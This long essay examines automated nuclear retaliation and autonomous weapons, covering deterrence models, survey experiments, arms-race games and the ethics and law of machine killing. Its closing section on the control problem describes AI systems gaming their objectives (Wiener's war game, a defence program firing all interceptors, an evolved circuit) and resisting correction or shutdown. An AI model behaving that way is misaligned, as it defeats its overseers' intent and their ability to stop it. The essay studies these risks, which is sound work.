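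Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped develop Perimeter, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who hears that missiles are coming would otherwise have to launch at once or risk never being able to, but with Perimeter he can switch the system on and wait. If the warning is false, no bombs explode and Perimeter does nothing. This is the best argument for automating any part of nuclear retaliation, because the machine gives people more time. The machine's task is also much easier, since a nuclear explosion is harder to misidentify than a dot on a radar screen.

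Perimeter was still a poor deterrent in one respect, because a threat influences only those who know about it and the Soviet government kept the system secret. When a journalist described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, he replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Lowther and McGiffin say that the United States did learn of Perimeter and signalled that it would not target the Soviet leaders directly. They also cite a retired Russian general who said the system had been improved and still worked. RAND lists Perimeter falsely indicating an attack as one of three main ways a nuclear war could begin by accident.

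### The American proposal

Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the United States consider a dead hand of its own. The president would decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. An AI system would detect an attack, select the response the president had chosen for it and direct the launch.

This would make the system's task much harder than Perimeter's. The Soviet system waited for explosions and for silence from the leadership. The American one would act on its own assessment of missiles still in flight, before any explosions could prove the attack real, so it would lack the feature that made Perimeter a safeguard against false alarms.

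The two writers admitted that a program can't learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, as it can the board game Go. They thought a narrow system that helped people detect attacks and compare planned options was more realistic than one that learned for itself. They also wrote that AI "is no panacea" and that experts' fears of losing control of it deserved attention. Besides stronger retaliatory forces, they discussed striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, and stationing missiles close to rivals so that the rivals would also have little time to react and might agree to arms control. Their main concern was that Washington had no adequate plan for dealing with shrinking decision times, whichever option it chose. A few weeks later, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

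### How likely does retaliation have to be?

A simple calculation shows what automation could add. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a first strike, in whatever units it uses to compare outcomes, and would lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If *p* is the probability of retaliation, the attacker can expect

10 − 100*p*.

This is negative when *p* is above 10%, so a rational adversary would not attack. In general, to deter an attack, the probability of retaliation has to exceed the gain divided by the loss.

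Now suppose the attacker thinks decapitation would leave only a 5% chance of retaliation. Its expected gain is 10 − 5 = 5, so the attack looks worthwhile. If the victim installs an automatic system that would retaliate with 90% probability, the attacker's expected gain falls to 10 − 90 = −80, which restores deterrence.

But anything else that raised the probability of retaliation above 10% would also deter this attacker. If the victim's submarines made retaliation 50% likely, the attacker would expect to lose 40 and would not attack. Raising the probability from 50% to 90% would increase the expected loss but would not change the attacker's decision.

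The machine may also launch by mistake. If the chance of this is 0.1% a year, the chance that the system starts an unintended nuclear war within 50 years is about 5% (1 − 0.999^50).

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how likely a deliberate attack would be without automation. If it were 0.05% a year, or about 2.5% over 50 years, even a machine that deterred every attack would double the danger. If it were 0.5% a year, or about 22% over 50 years, the same machine would cut the danger by more than three-quarters. Nobody knows the true probabilities. A state that already has submarines an enemy cannot find is probably closer to the first case, and a state that expects to lose its leaders and most of its missiles in the first half hour is probably closer to the second.

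Switching the system on only in a crisis reduces the risk of an accident. If it ran for 5 of the 50 years with the same accident rate, the chance of an accidental launch would be about 0.5%. The rate may well be higher in a crisis, though, because non-nuclear bombs could cut the communications link, and Perimeter treated the loss of that link as a sign that the leaders were dead.

### An experiment on automated threats

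The deterrence argument depends on people finding an automated threat more convincing than one a person would have to carry out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this in Britain. They compared a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window is likely to win, provided the other driver sees him do it. Similarly, a leader might win by handing the launch decision to a computer, because the fact that launching is suicidal wouldn't stop the computer from doing it.

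The participants read a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect such an attack. Western intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has switched the system on.

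The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the first study, each person read one of these two versions, which explicitly stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The researchers left out that statement in the second study because a real system might include an override. In the third, members of parliament read both versions in random order, with the same wording as in the second. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

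| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
| Did they think Russia more likely to carry out the threat? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Were they less willing to defy it? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did they think an accidental launch more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

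In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the threat under Putin's control. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, reports that between 42% and 47% still supported defying Putin. In their 2026 essay, the researchers called the changes "meaningful but modest".

The results for MPs matter most, because MPs are closest to the people who would decide. They were more willing to give in to the automated threat, even though they thought Russia hardly any more likely to carry it out. The researchers suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. A nine-point difference among 117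 MPs is only about ten people, so another sample could easily give a larger or smaller difference.

The first study also reveals a weakness in automated threats. A threat gives people a reason to obey only if obeying makes them safer. Suppose they think a nuclear strike is 50% likely if NATO defies Putin and 20% likely if it does not. Obeying then lowers the risk by 30 points. If automation raises both figures by 12 or 13 points, obeying still lowers the risk by about 30. In the study, automation raised the perceived risks of a deliberate and an accidental launch by about the same amount, so the added fear gave people little extra reason to obey, unless they thought giving in would end the crisis and get the machine switched off.

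The scenario also made things easy for Putin by telling participants that the system was real and running. An actual government would have to convince its enemies of this. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that it would be unlikely to share the source code, since an enemy could search it for flaws. It would also have a good reason to bluff, since a successful bluff brings the benefit of the threat without the risk of an accident. They think reasonable suspicion might be enough to make an enemy hesitate, but they did not vary how certain participants were that the system was real.

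In this story, the automated threat helps an invader keep what he has taken. A device that protects a state from a first strike can also protect its conquests, so even a reliable dead hand would not necessarily make the world more peaceful. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that NATO countries should not build one.

### When each state automates because the other may

Michael wants more autonomous weapons partly because China could build them too. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that Russia and China "are not constrained by the same moral dilemmas" as Americans. The worry is that a state will lose if it keeps people in control and its rival does not.

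This can be written as a game between two states, A and B. Each decides whether to keep people in control or to automate, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each state, and higher is better.

| | B keeps people in control | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in control** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A automates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

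A does better by automating whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps people in control, and 2 instead of 1 if B automates. B reasons in the same way, so both automate and get 2, although both could have had 3 by keeping people in control. Neither government has to be reckless for this to happen, and one that sincerely dislikes such weapons may still build them.

The conclusion can change once the numbers include the harm an automated system can do to its owner. Suppose the risk of accidents makes automating worse by 2. A state that automates alone now gets 2 instead of 4, and one that automates alongside its rival gets 0 instead of 2. Keeping people in control is then better whatever the rival does, so a state has no reason to copy a rival that automates. If the risk makes automating worse by only 0.5, automating is still the better choice. The race argument is therefore much stronger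 for small drones, whose accidents an army can survive, than for nuclear launch.

A state also gains little by automating if both states can retaliate after any attack. B may respond faster than A, but A's submarines can still strike back, so A can wait. Waiting is then worth about 3 to A even if B has automated, and automating alone brings B about 3 instead of 4. Any risk of accidents then makes it better to keep people in control. Because of this mutual vulnerability, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger retaliatory forces as the surest protection against automated threats. The two states may not be equally secure, however. ChinaTalk's podcast episode *Nukes and AI* argues that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and that the United States does not. It also raises the possibility that future AI could make the oceans transparent, so that submarines would no longer be safe.

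Missile shields can also weaken mutual vulnerability. If a shield reduced the attacker's loss from 100 to 20, retaliation would have to be more than 50% likely, rather than more than 10%, to deter the attack worth 10 in the earlier calculation. A state facing such a shield has reason to build more missiles or to make its retaliation more certain, perhaps by automating it. CSIS's *America's 'Golden Dome' Explained* reports that Russia, China and North Korea have warned that Golden Dome would disrupt strategic stability. According to an official statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), the shield would also protect America's ability to strike back. Golden Dome could therefore give the United States less reason to automate its retaliation and give its rivals more reason to automate theirs.

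Verification could also keep both states from automating. If A could see whether B had automated, it could promise to keep people in control for as long as B did. B would then gain only briefly by automating, because A would soon follow and both would end up with 2. But a launcher that waits for an officer's order may look identical from a satellite to one that waits for a program's order, and new software could turn one into the other. Spies or intercepted messages may help, though Schwartz and Horowitz expect an agreement against automated launch to be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify. Verification matters less when each state can see that it would harm itself by automating.

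### When the machines respond to each other

The game also treats "both automate" as a fairly stable outcome worth 2. It may be much worse, because each machine would then respond to the other.

Suppose country A's system moves its missiles out of their bases whenever country B's forces go on alert, and B's system raises its alert level whenever A's missiles move. Each rule seems cautious. Then a faulty sensor in A reports that B has gone on alert. A's missiles move, B's system raises its alert level in response, and the false report becomes true. If the systems also have rules to attack radars or satellites at higher alert levels, they could start a war before either government has met to discuss the situation. Both systems would have followed their rules, so testing each one separately might not have revealed the problem.

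Automated trading has already produced something like this. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs helped erase about a trillion dollars from the value of the American stock market in minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz use the case to show that machines can act too fast for people to notice and correct an error. The market recovered, but a bombed city could not recover in the same way. Stock exchanges can also halt all trading when prices fall too fast, while no one has the authority to halt two rival armies.

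*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cautions that AI can raise the risk of inadvertent escalation even as it speeds up nuclear decisions and improves warning. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that if AI makes conventional war much faster, a state that fears sudden defeat may automate its nuclear forces before an enemy can reach its leaders. The race in drones could then make a dead hand more attractive, even to a government that would not otherwise want one.

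Two states can reduce this risk by requiring a person's approval before their systems take any step that the other state might read as preparation for an attack. Interceptors could still fire at incoming missiles within seconds. Requiring approval would slow each state down, but it would give officers time to call their counterparts and find out about the faulty sensor.

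## The case that killing must remain a human decision

In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) rejects Arkin's standard for when an army should use a machine. Suppose soldiers kill three civilians for every ten enemy fighters, and a machine in the same battles would kill two. By Arkin's standard, the army should use the machine. But a soldier who carelessly killed two civilians could not excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers usually kill three. Soldiers can avoid every deliberate or careless killing of a civilian, so Sparrow thinks it is reasonable to demand perfection from them, even though armies seldom achieve it.

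This argument works against careless killing, but an army that tested a machine for years may not have been careless if the machine then kills a civilian. Opponents of autonomous weapons therefore need to explain why a machine's mistake is worse than a person's, or why a machine should not kill even when it makes no mistake. Most appeal to responsibility for the deaths, to respect for the people killed, or to the law of war.

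### Why there may be nobody to blame

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible, because a machine made the decision. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), introduced the idea with civilian examples. In one of them, the lifts in an office tower learn from the traffic in the building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting at great cost. Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

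1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual settles who had control. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it. The lifts adapted to traffic that their makers never saw.
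4. Neither the makers nor the operator could therefore predict or prevent what the machine did.
5. So nobody had enough control for it to be fair to hold them responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so he expected the gap to widen.

His argument applies best to machines that keep learning after delivery. An army can train a drone's recognition software, stop the training and test the finished version, which then follows the same rules on every flight. The makers still can't read those rules, because a neural network has no list of what it has learned. But they can measure how often the software makes mistakes, and an officer who knows the error rate has some control over the risk he takes.

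Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system understood the situation and had a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers whom a court should try instead:

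1. An army may fight only in ways that leave someone responsible for the deaths. Otherwise it treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives cannot find out who killed them and why.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets. A system that learns from experience can also make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, as grown children do.
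3. The commander is not responsible either. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, and he answers for it. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, his orders influence the choice without determining it, so it would be unfair to punish him.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment has to make someone suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be a moral person. Its destruction would then matter as much as a soldier's death, so the army would gain nothing morally by sending it.
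5. Nobody is therefore responsible, and it is wrong to use such a machine.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to answer for what they do. He recognises that an army could hold the commanding officer responsible for everything the weapons do, but it would then sometimes punish an officer for something he could not control.

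The argument depends heavily on the kind of machine. Sparrow's aircraft acts for reasons of its own, but he wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A drone that mistakes a raised arm for a rifle has misclassified an image, and the officer who launched it is in much the same position as one who fired a shell that missed its target.

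### Commanders, learner drivers and bridges

One reply is that the doctrine of command responsibility already makes a commander criminally responsible for his troops' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. By analogy, an officer who launched a machine that had already bombed one surrendering column could hardly claim ignorance when it bombed another.

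But the doctrine presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. It is simpler to treat the machine as a weapon and its launch as the officer's own act. The ICRC takes this view in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), arguing that a person always makes the decision to launch and that people remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful. This covers reckless and careless officers, but not an officer who checked everything he reasonably could before his weapon did something nobody had expected.

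Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, which they call a "blank check". This would give the relatives of those killed someone to hold to account. However, accepting the blame for a robot would not make a general guilty of what it did, just as a mother who offers to go to prison for her son's crime does not become guilty of it.

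Simpson and Müller (2015) reply more thoroughly in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They think the comparison with child soldiers works against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children and sent them to kill, and he is clearly responsible for those killings. Similarly, it is negligent to let a learner driver take a car out alone. The immature judgment of a child, a learner or a robot does not excuse the adults who put them in charge.

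Simpson and Müller then consider accidents in which everyone took proper care. Engineers build a bridge to carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame. But if it collapses after rain that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. Similarly, a regulator might license a malaria drug that makes one patient in a thousand hallucinate. The company may owe that patient compensation even though it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

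Simpson and Müller would have public authorities set a tolerance level for robots, meaning how reliably a robot must spare civilians. Engineers would build robots to that standard, and officers would use them only in conditions the authorities had approved. Anyone who failed in their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part and a robot still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame, as with the bridge.

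An obvious difference is that people choose to cross bridges, while the enemy's civilians never agreed to face robots. Simpson and Müller answer with a comparison of risks. Let *r*₁ be a civilian's risk of being unjustly killed by an all-human army, and *r*₂ the risk from an army with robots. They require that

*r*₂ < *r*₁

and that *r*₂ be as low as technology allows. The civilians are then safer as well, like villagers whose new dam is less likely to drown them than the river was.

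They also care who bears the risk. In one of their examples, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can reduce the danger in different ways:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Raise the risk for a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
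| Remove the risk for half and halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Raising the risk for a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but Simpson and Müller reject it because it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of others. They think robots are more like the last policy, because the army's own soldiers escape the danger, the enemy's civilians face less of it, and nobody is worse off.

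That may not be true of a real robot. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), biased algorithms could disproportionately harm people of colour, women and people with disabilities. If a robot halved the average risk but often mistook crutches for rifles, people on crutches would be in the position of the unlucky million, and Simpson and Müller's principle would count against the robot. Their argument therefore needs risk figures for each group of civilians as well as an average.

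With such figures, the answer is a good one for a weapon that pursues fixed goals and fails at a known rate. It works less well for Sparrow's aircraft, since nobody can set a failure rate for decisions they cannot anticipate. Simpson and Müller would blame the people who deployed the aircraft, as they blame Kony. This seems fair if those people knew they could not predict what it would do.

### Respect for the person killed

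Some people would object to a machine killing an enemy soldier even if the attack was lawful and an officer took full responsibility. Sparrow grants that machines might become better than people at telling targets apart in restricted settings, such as combat between submarines or aircraft. He bases his objection on the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that people must treat their enemies as persons even in war. A rifleman who shoots an enemy has at least identified him as a combatant, and might have noticed if he were a medic. When a machine selects the target, nobody seems to have considered the man at all.

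Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised a similar concern in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons and asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong, and so unjustified even if it saved lives. A year earlier, the philosopher Peter Asaro had argued that a lawful decision to take a life requires human judgment, as a fair trial does, and that people may not delegate it to an automatic process. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser add that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this claim and Sparrow's, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

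In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target humans autonomously, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that autonomous weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

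The usual reply is that killing people with shells or landmines is no more respectful than killing them with autonomous weapons. A gun crew that fires at map coordinates may never see the people it kills, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to Sparrow that shares his title, argues that the moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion.

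Sparrow concedes much of this. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a target 1,000 kilometres away probably has no idea who will die. If a robot is also only a tool, the officer who sends it does the killing, and he can respect his enemies as much as the missile officer does. Sparrow appeals instead to convention. Mutilating a dead soldier is a war crime, even though it causes him no pain, because people understand it as an expression of contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots licensed to kill, and takes this to show that most people would see being killed by one as deeply disrespectful. He admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics might like, but thinks it is enough to support a treaty banning the weapons.

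Simpson and Müller expect the convention to change. Shoppers were reluctant to use self-checkout machines until they got used to them, and hardly anyone now considers the use of artillery insulting. Their prediction is plausible, but people can get used to bad things as well as harmless ones. Long practice also doesn't always bring acceptance, since armies have mutilated corpses for thousands of years and it still isn't respectable.

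Landmines are also an awkward example for defenders of autonomous weapons, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines. But the ICRC attributes the ban to the mines' indiscriminate effects, so the ban supports a legal objection better than one about dignity.

The preferences of the people in danger also matter. Sparrow discusses a claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes, which people controlled remotely, to the Pakistani army's much more destructive operations. He replies that this isn't meaningful consent, because the alternative was a worse attack. He is right that someone who picks the lesser danger has not agreed to either. But if villagers would rather face a robot, it seems odd to send soldiers instead for the sake of the villagers' dignity. The argument from respect is a good reason to prefer a human decision when the risks are about equal,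 but it is hard to see how it could justify many extra deaths.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law places three main duties on an attacker:

- **Distinction.** Attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and so are soldiers who are surrendering or helpless from wounds.
- **Proportionality.** Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
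- **Precautions.** Check the target, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

Even distinguishing protected civilians from lawful targets can depend on things no sensor detects. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same theft whether he planned to sell the weapons for his own profit or take them to the enemy. He remains protected from attack in the first case, but in the second soldiers may attack him while he does it.

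Critics call proportionality a judgment because the law sets no numerical threshold for excessive harm and the value of a target depends on the rest of the war. Sparrow says an attacker must consider factors including the purpose of the attack, other ways of achieving it, the chance of another opportunity and the consequences of waiting.

Suppose a fuel lorry is parked beside a market, and an attack on it would probably kill three civilians. In the morning the lorry is about to supply tanks that threaten a town, so the attack may be lawful. By noon the tank crews have surrendered, so three deaths would be excessive, although a drone overhead would see the same lorry and market. In Arkin's prototype, someone would have to lower the lorry's score for military importance.

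Headquarters could do that by radio, if the radio worked. Better software might also understand the wider battle. In 2016 Sparrow found it difficult to imagine a computer making such judgments without human-level general intelligence. Language models can now discuss every factor on his list, so it would be rash to rule out a program ever weighing them. But a fluent discussion doesn't show that the model would decide well.

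The ICRC's main legal point is that the duties apply to people, so it would hold even if the software improved. The officers who plan or decide on an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment. An officer could use a program's assessment that three deaths would be excessive, but he would still have the duty to decide.

On this view, a person need not approve every strike. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody makes another decision after that. The officer who activates it must therefore make sure beforehand that every strike it could carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. He can probably do this for a gun that fires only at missiles over an empty sea, but not for a drone that may attack any lorry in a town over the next six hours, because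 he doesn't know what the lorries will be carrying or who will be standing beside them.

Another proposal is that the machine should refer hard cases to a person. Sparrow objects that recognising a hard case takes the same judgment as resolving one. This is overstated, since a nurse may notice that a rash looks strange without being able to diagnose it. Still, a machine that misreads a situation with high confidence will not refer it to anyone.

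### A soldier who puts down his rifle

Suppose an officer sends an armed drone into a wood for 30 minutes to find and attack enemy soldiers. He has good evidence that no civilians are there, and when he launches the drone, every soldier in the wood is fighting and is a lawful target.

Ten minutes later, one of them decides to give up. He bends to lay down his rifle. The drone's sensors register an armed man changing position, as they would if he were getting ready to shoot. He then waves a white shirt. Governments disagree about what this means. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among those that interpret a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States interpret it as a request to talk. A soldier facing him could shout an order, see whether he obeyed and check what his comrades were doing. Nearby, another man lies still. He may be unconscious, in which case the law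 protects him, or he may be waiting in ambush.

Once the first man has clearly shown that he is surrendering, it is unlawful to attack him. No military gain could justify killing him, so proportionality doesn't apply. Although the officer's judgment was correct when he made it, it is now out of date. Someone ought to call off the attack, but nobody is watching to see the surrender.

A defender could point out that an artillery shell fired into the wood might kill the same man, and that the gunners would have broken no law if they could not have known he had surrendered. But a shell lands within about a minute, at a place the gunners chose because soldiers were fighting there. The drone searches for individuals for half an hour, and more of them may surrender as the attack goes on. The officer could limit the drone to one minute, but that would leave it little time to search.

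Soldiers could also carry beacons that signal surrender, an idea Sparrow considers. A beacon might help the man with the white shirt, if his army had issued him one and the drone could detect it, but it would not help an unconscious man who had never switched his on.

The problem gets worse as the number of weapons grows. The ICRC thinks that an army releasing hundreds of drones that could not recognise surrender might amount to a denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The law forbids denying quarter, whatever the military advantage.

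Soldiers also shoot people who are trying to surrender. If the drone did so less often, Arkin would have a strong reason to prefer it. The ICRC objects that an officer cannot assess the legal status of a person the drone has not yet selected, so at most he knows how often the drone is right. They disagree about whether a good record can replace an assessment of the individual. The law forgives a soldier's honest mistakes, so it would be strange to demand that a machine make none. But the soldier, unlike the officer who launched the drone, had a chance to notice that the person was trying to surrender.

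### What the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch want

Neither organisation is asking states to ban every autonomous weapon. As of August 2026, the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people covered any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to the landmine ban's. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them, and that police would use them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

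The draft that governments had before them that month did not ban the weapons from targeting people or limit them to targeting objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for both rules but still considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations.

For autonomous weapons that remained legal, the ICRC's position paper proposes limits on the duration, area and scale of their use. Armies could use them only where no civilians are present, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off. Most existing autonomous weapons already come close to meeting these conditions. They attack missiles, radars or warships, usually away from civilians, and almost all have a human supervisor. The proposed treaty would therefore take little away from armies now, and the ICRC wants it adopted while that is still the case.

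In March 2026, Human Rights Watch said it expected autonomous weapons to have trouble telling civilians from combatants and picking up subtle signs of what people intend. It also argued that their opacity would make it difficult to hold operators or developers accountable. This last argument is more modest than Sparrow's because it concerns what a court could prove. Designers might partly address it with good records of what the machine detected and what its operators knew.

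On 12 November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots called for a year of negotiations on a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The governments meeting in Geneva later that month did not agree to negotiate one.

### Missiles, tanks and soldiers

The objections rule out different weapons:

| Objection | Gun that shoots down missiles | Drone that hunts tanks | Drone that hunts soldiers |
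|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would be responsible | Allows it | Forbids it if nobody can foresee its choices | Forbids it if nobody can foresee its choices |
| It shows no respect for the people it kills | Allows it, since the target is an object | Unclear, because the crew will die | Forbids it |
| People must judge whether an attack is lawful | Allows it where aircraft and civilians are absent | Allows it within strict limits | Forbids it in nearly every realistic battle |

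None of them forbids every autonomous weapon. Sparrow calls for a ban on autonomous weapons, but he counts only systems complex enough to leave some doubt about what they will attack and why, which excludes automatic guns on warships.

Tanks are the difficult case for the argument from dignity. Under the ICRC's proposal, a drone may attack a tank in response to its shape or heat, but drones that react to a human body are forbidden. This makes sense as a legal rule, since a tank is much less likely than a person to become protected before the drone strikes. But a tank usually has three or four people inside, and the drone kills them without anyone having considered them as individuals. If it is degrading for a machine to select an infantryman, it is hard to see why a machine may select a tank and burn its crew. Someone who relies on dignity must therefore either forbid more than the ICRC does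 or explain why the crew's armour makes a moral difference.

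## The case from the AI control problem

The objections from responsibility, respect and law apply even to a machine that does what its owners intended. People who worry about the control problem doubt that a very capable machine would do so. Such a machine pursues the goal that its designers wrote down or trained into it, which may differ from the goal they had in mind. Better logic leaves that difference in place while making the machine more effective at pursuing the wrong goal and possibly harder to stop.

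### Wiener's war-gaming machine

The argument began with a military example. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, thought that learning machines might well come to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. He reasoned from the draughts programs of his time, which reviewed their past games and adjusted how much weight they gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, a program could beat the person who wrote it.

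No machine could practise nuclear war in this way, because humanity would probably not survive enough wars to train it. Weapons would also change before anyone had collected enough experience. The machine would therefore have to learn from war games, as officers do. Wiener warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything people cared about, including national survival.

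Suppose a war game gives 3 points for each enemy missile silo destroyed and takes away 1 point for each home city lost. A first strike that destroys 50 silos but loses 100 cities scores 150 − 100 = 50, while keeping the peace scores 0. An officer who won this way would know it was only a game, but a machine trained on the score would learn to strike first.

In his later book *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that such a machine would pursue victory even if this meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmers included survival in their definition of victory. He also doubted that anyone could write good rules. There were no experts on wars in which both sides use atomic weapons, and there still are none, because nobody has fought one. As a result, people who guessed that the damage would be small could present themselves as patriots.

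Wiener also worried that people would notice a machine's mistake too late for stopping it to help. He compared the owner of a very fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who falls over because his nerves don't tell him where his limbs are. If people cannot step in once the machine has started, he wrote, they must be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Speed makes automation attractive in missile defence, but it also makes mistakes about the goal more dangerous.

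### How a better planner can do more harm

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a more mathematical version in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), where he wrote that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". If a system chooses the values of many variables but its goal depends on only some of them, it will often push the other variables to extremes, even if people care about them.

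For example, suppose a city has 100 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of hitting its target, and ten missiles are approaching. The designers score the defence program on the share of incoming missiles it destroys. If the program fires *n* interceptors at each missile, and each hits or misses independently, a missile gets through with probability 0.3^*n*.

| Interceptors fired at each missile | Chance that a given missile gets through | Interceptors left |
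|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 80 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 70 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 50 |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0 |

The score doesn't include how many interceptors are left, so the program scores highest by firing all of them. If a second wave arrives 20 minutes later, the city has no defence. A crude program that always fired three interceptors at each missile would have protected the city better, because it could not exploit the gap in its instructions.

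The designers could easily correct this by giving some value to unused interceptors. They might also remember the debris that falls on the suburbs and the airliners in the area. But they would probably forget something else, such as how a rival government will react to seeing a hundred launches at once. Tests would quickly reveal that the system runs out of interceptors, but an omission that matters only in a real crisis could remain hidden for years.

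Engineers have met surprises of this kind in harmless settings. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which researchers used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design met the requirement in a way the researchers had not considered, by using the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

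A really intelligent machine might understand what its designers meant and still not do it. Language models are already fairly good at working out what people mean. But Soares and colleagues argue that a system built to pursue one goal may realise that its programmers intended another, and that this gives it no reason to switch. Similarly, a tax lawyer may know what parliament intended by a rule and still use a loophole in it for a client.

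### Why most goals favour staying switched on

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the argument in its most general form. He defined intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If he is right, an army cannot infer that a machine has good aims because it reasons well.

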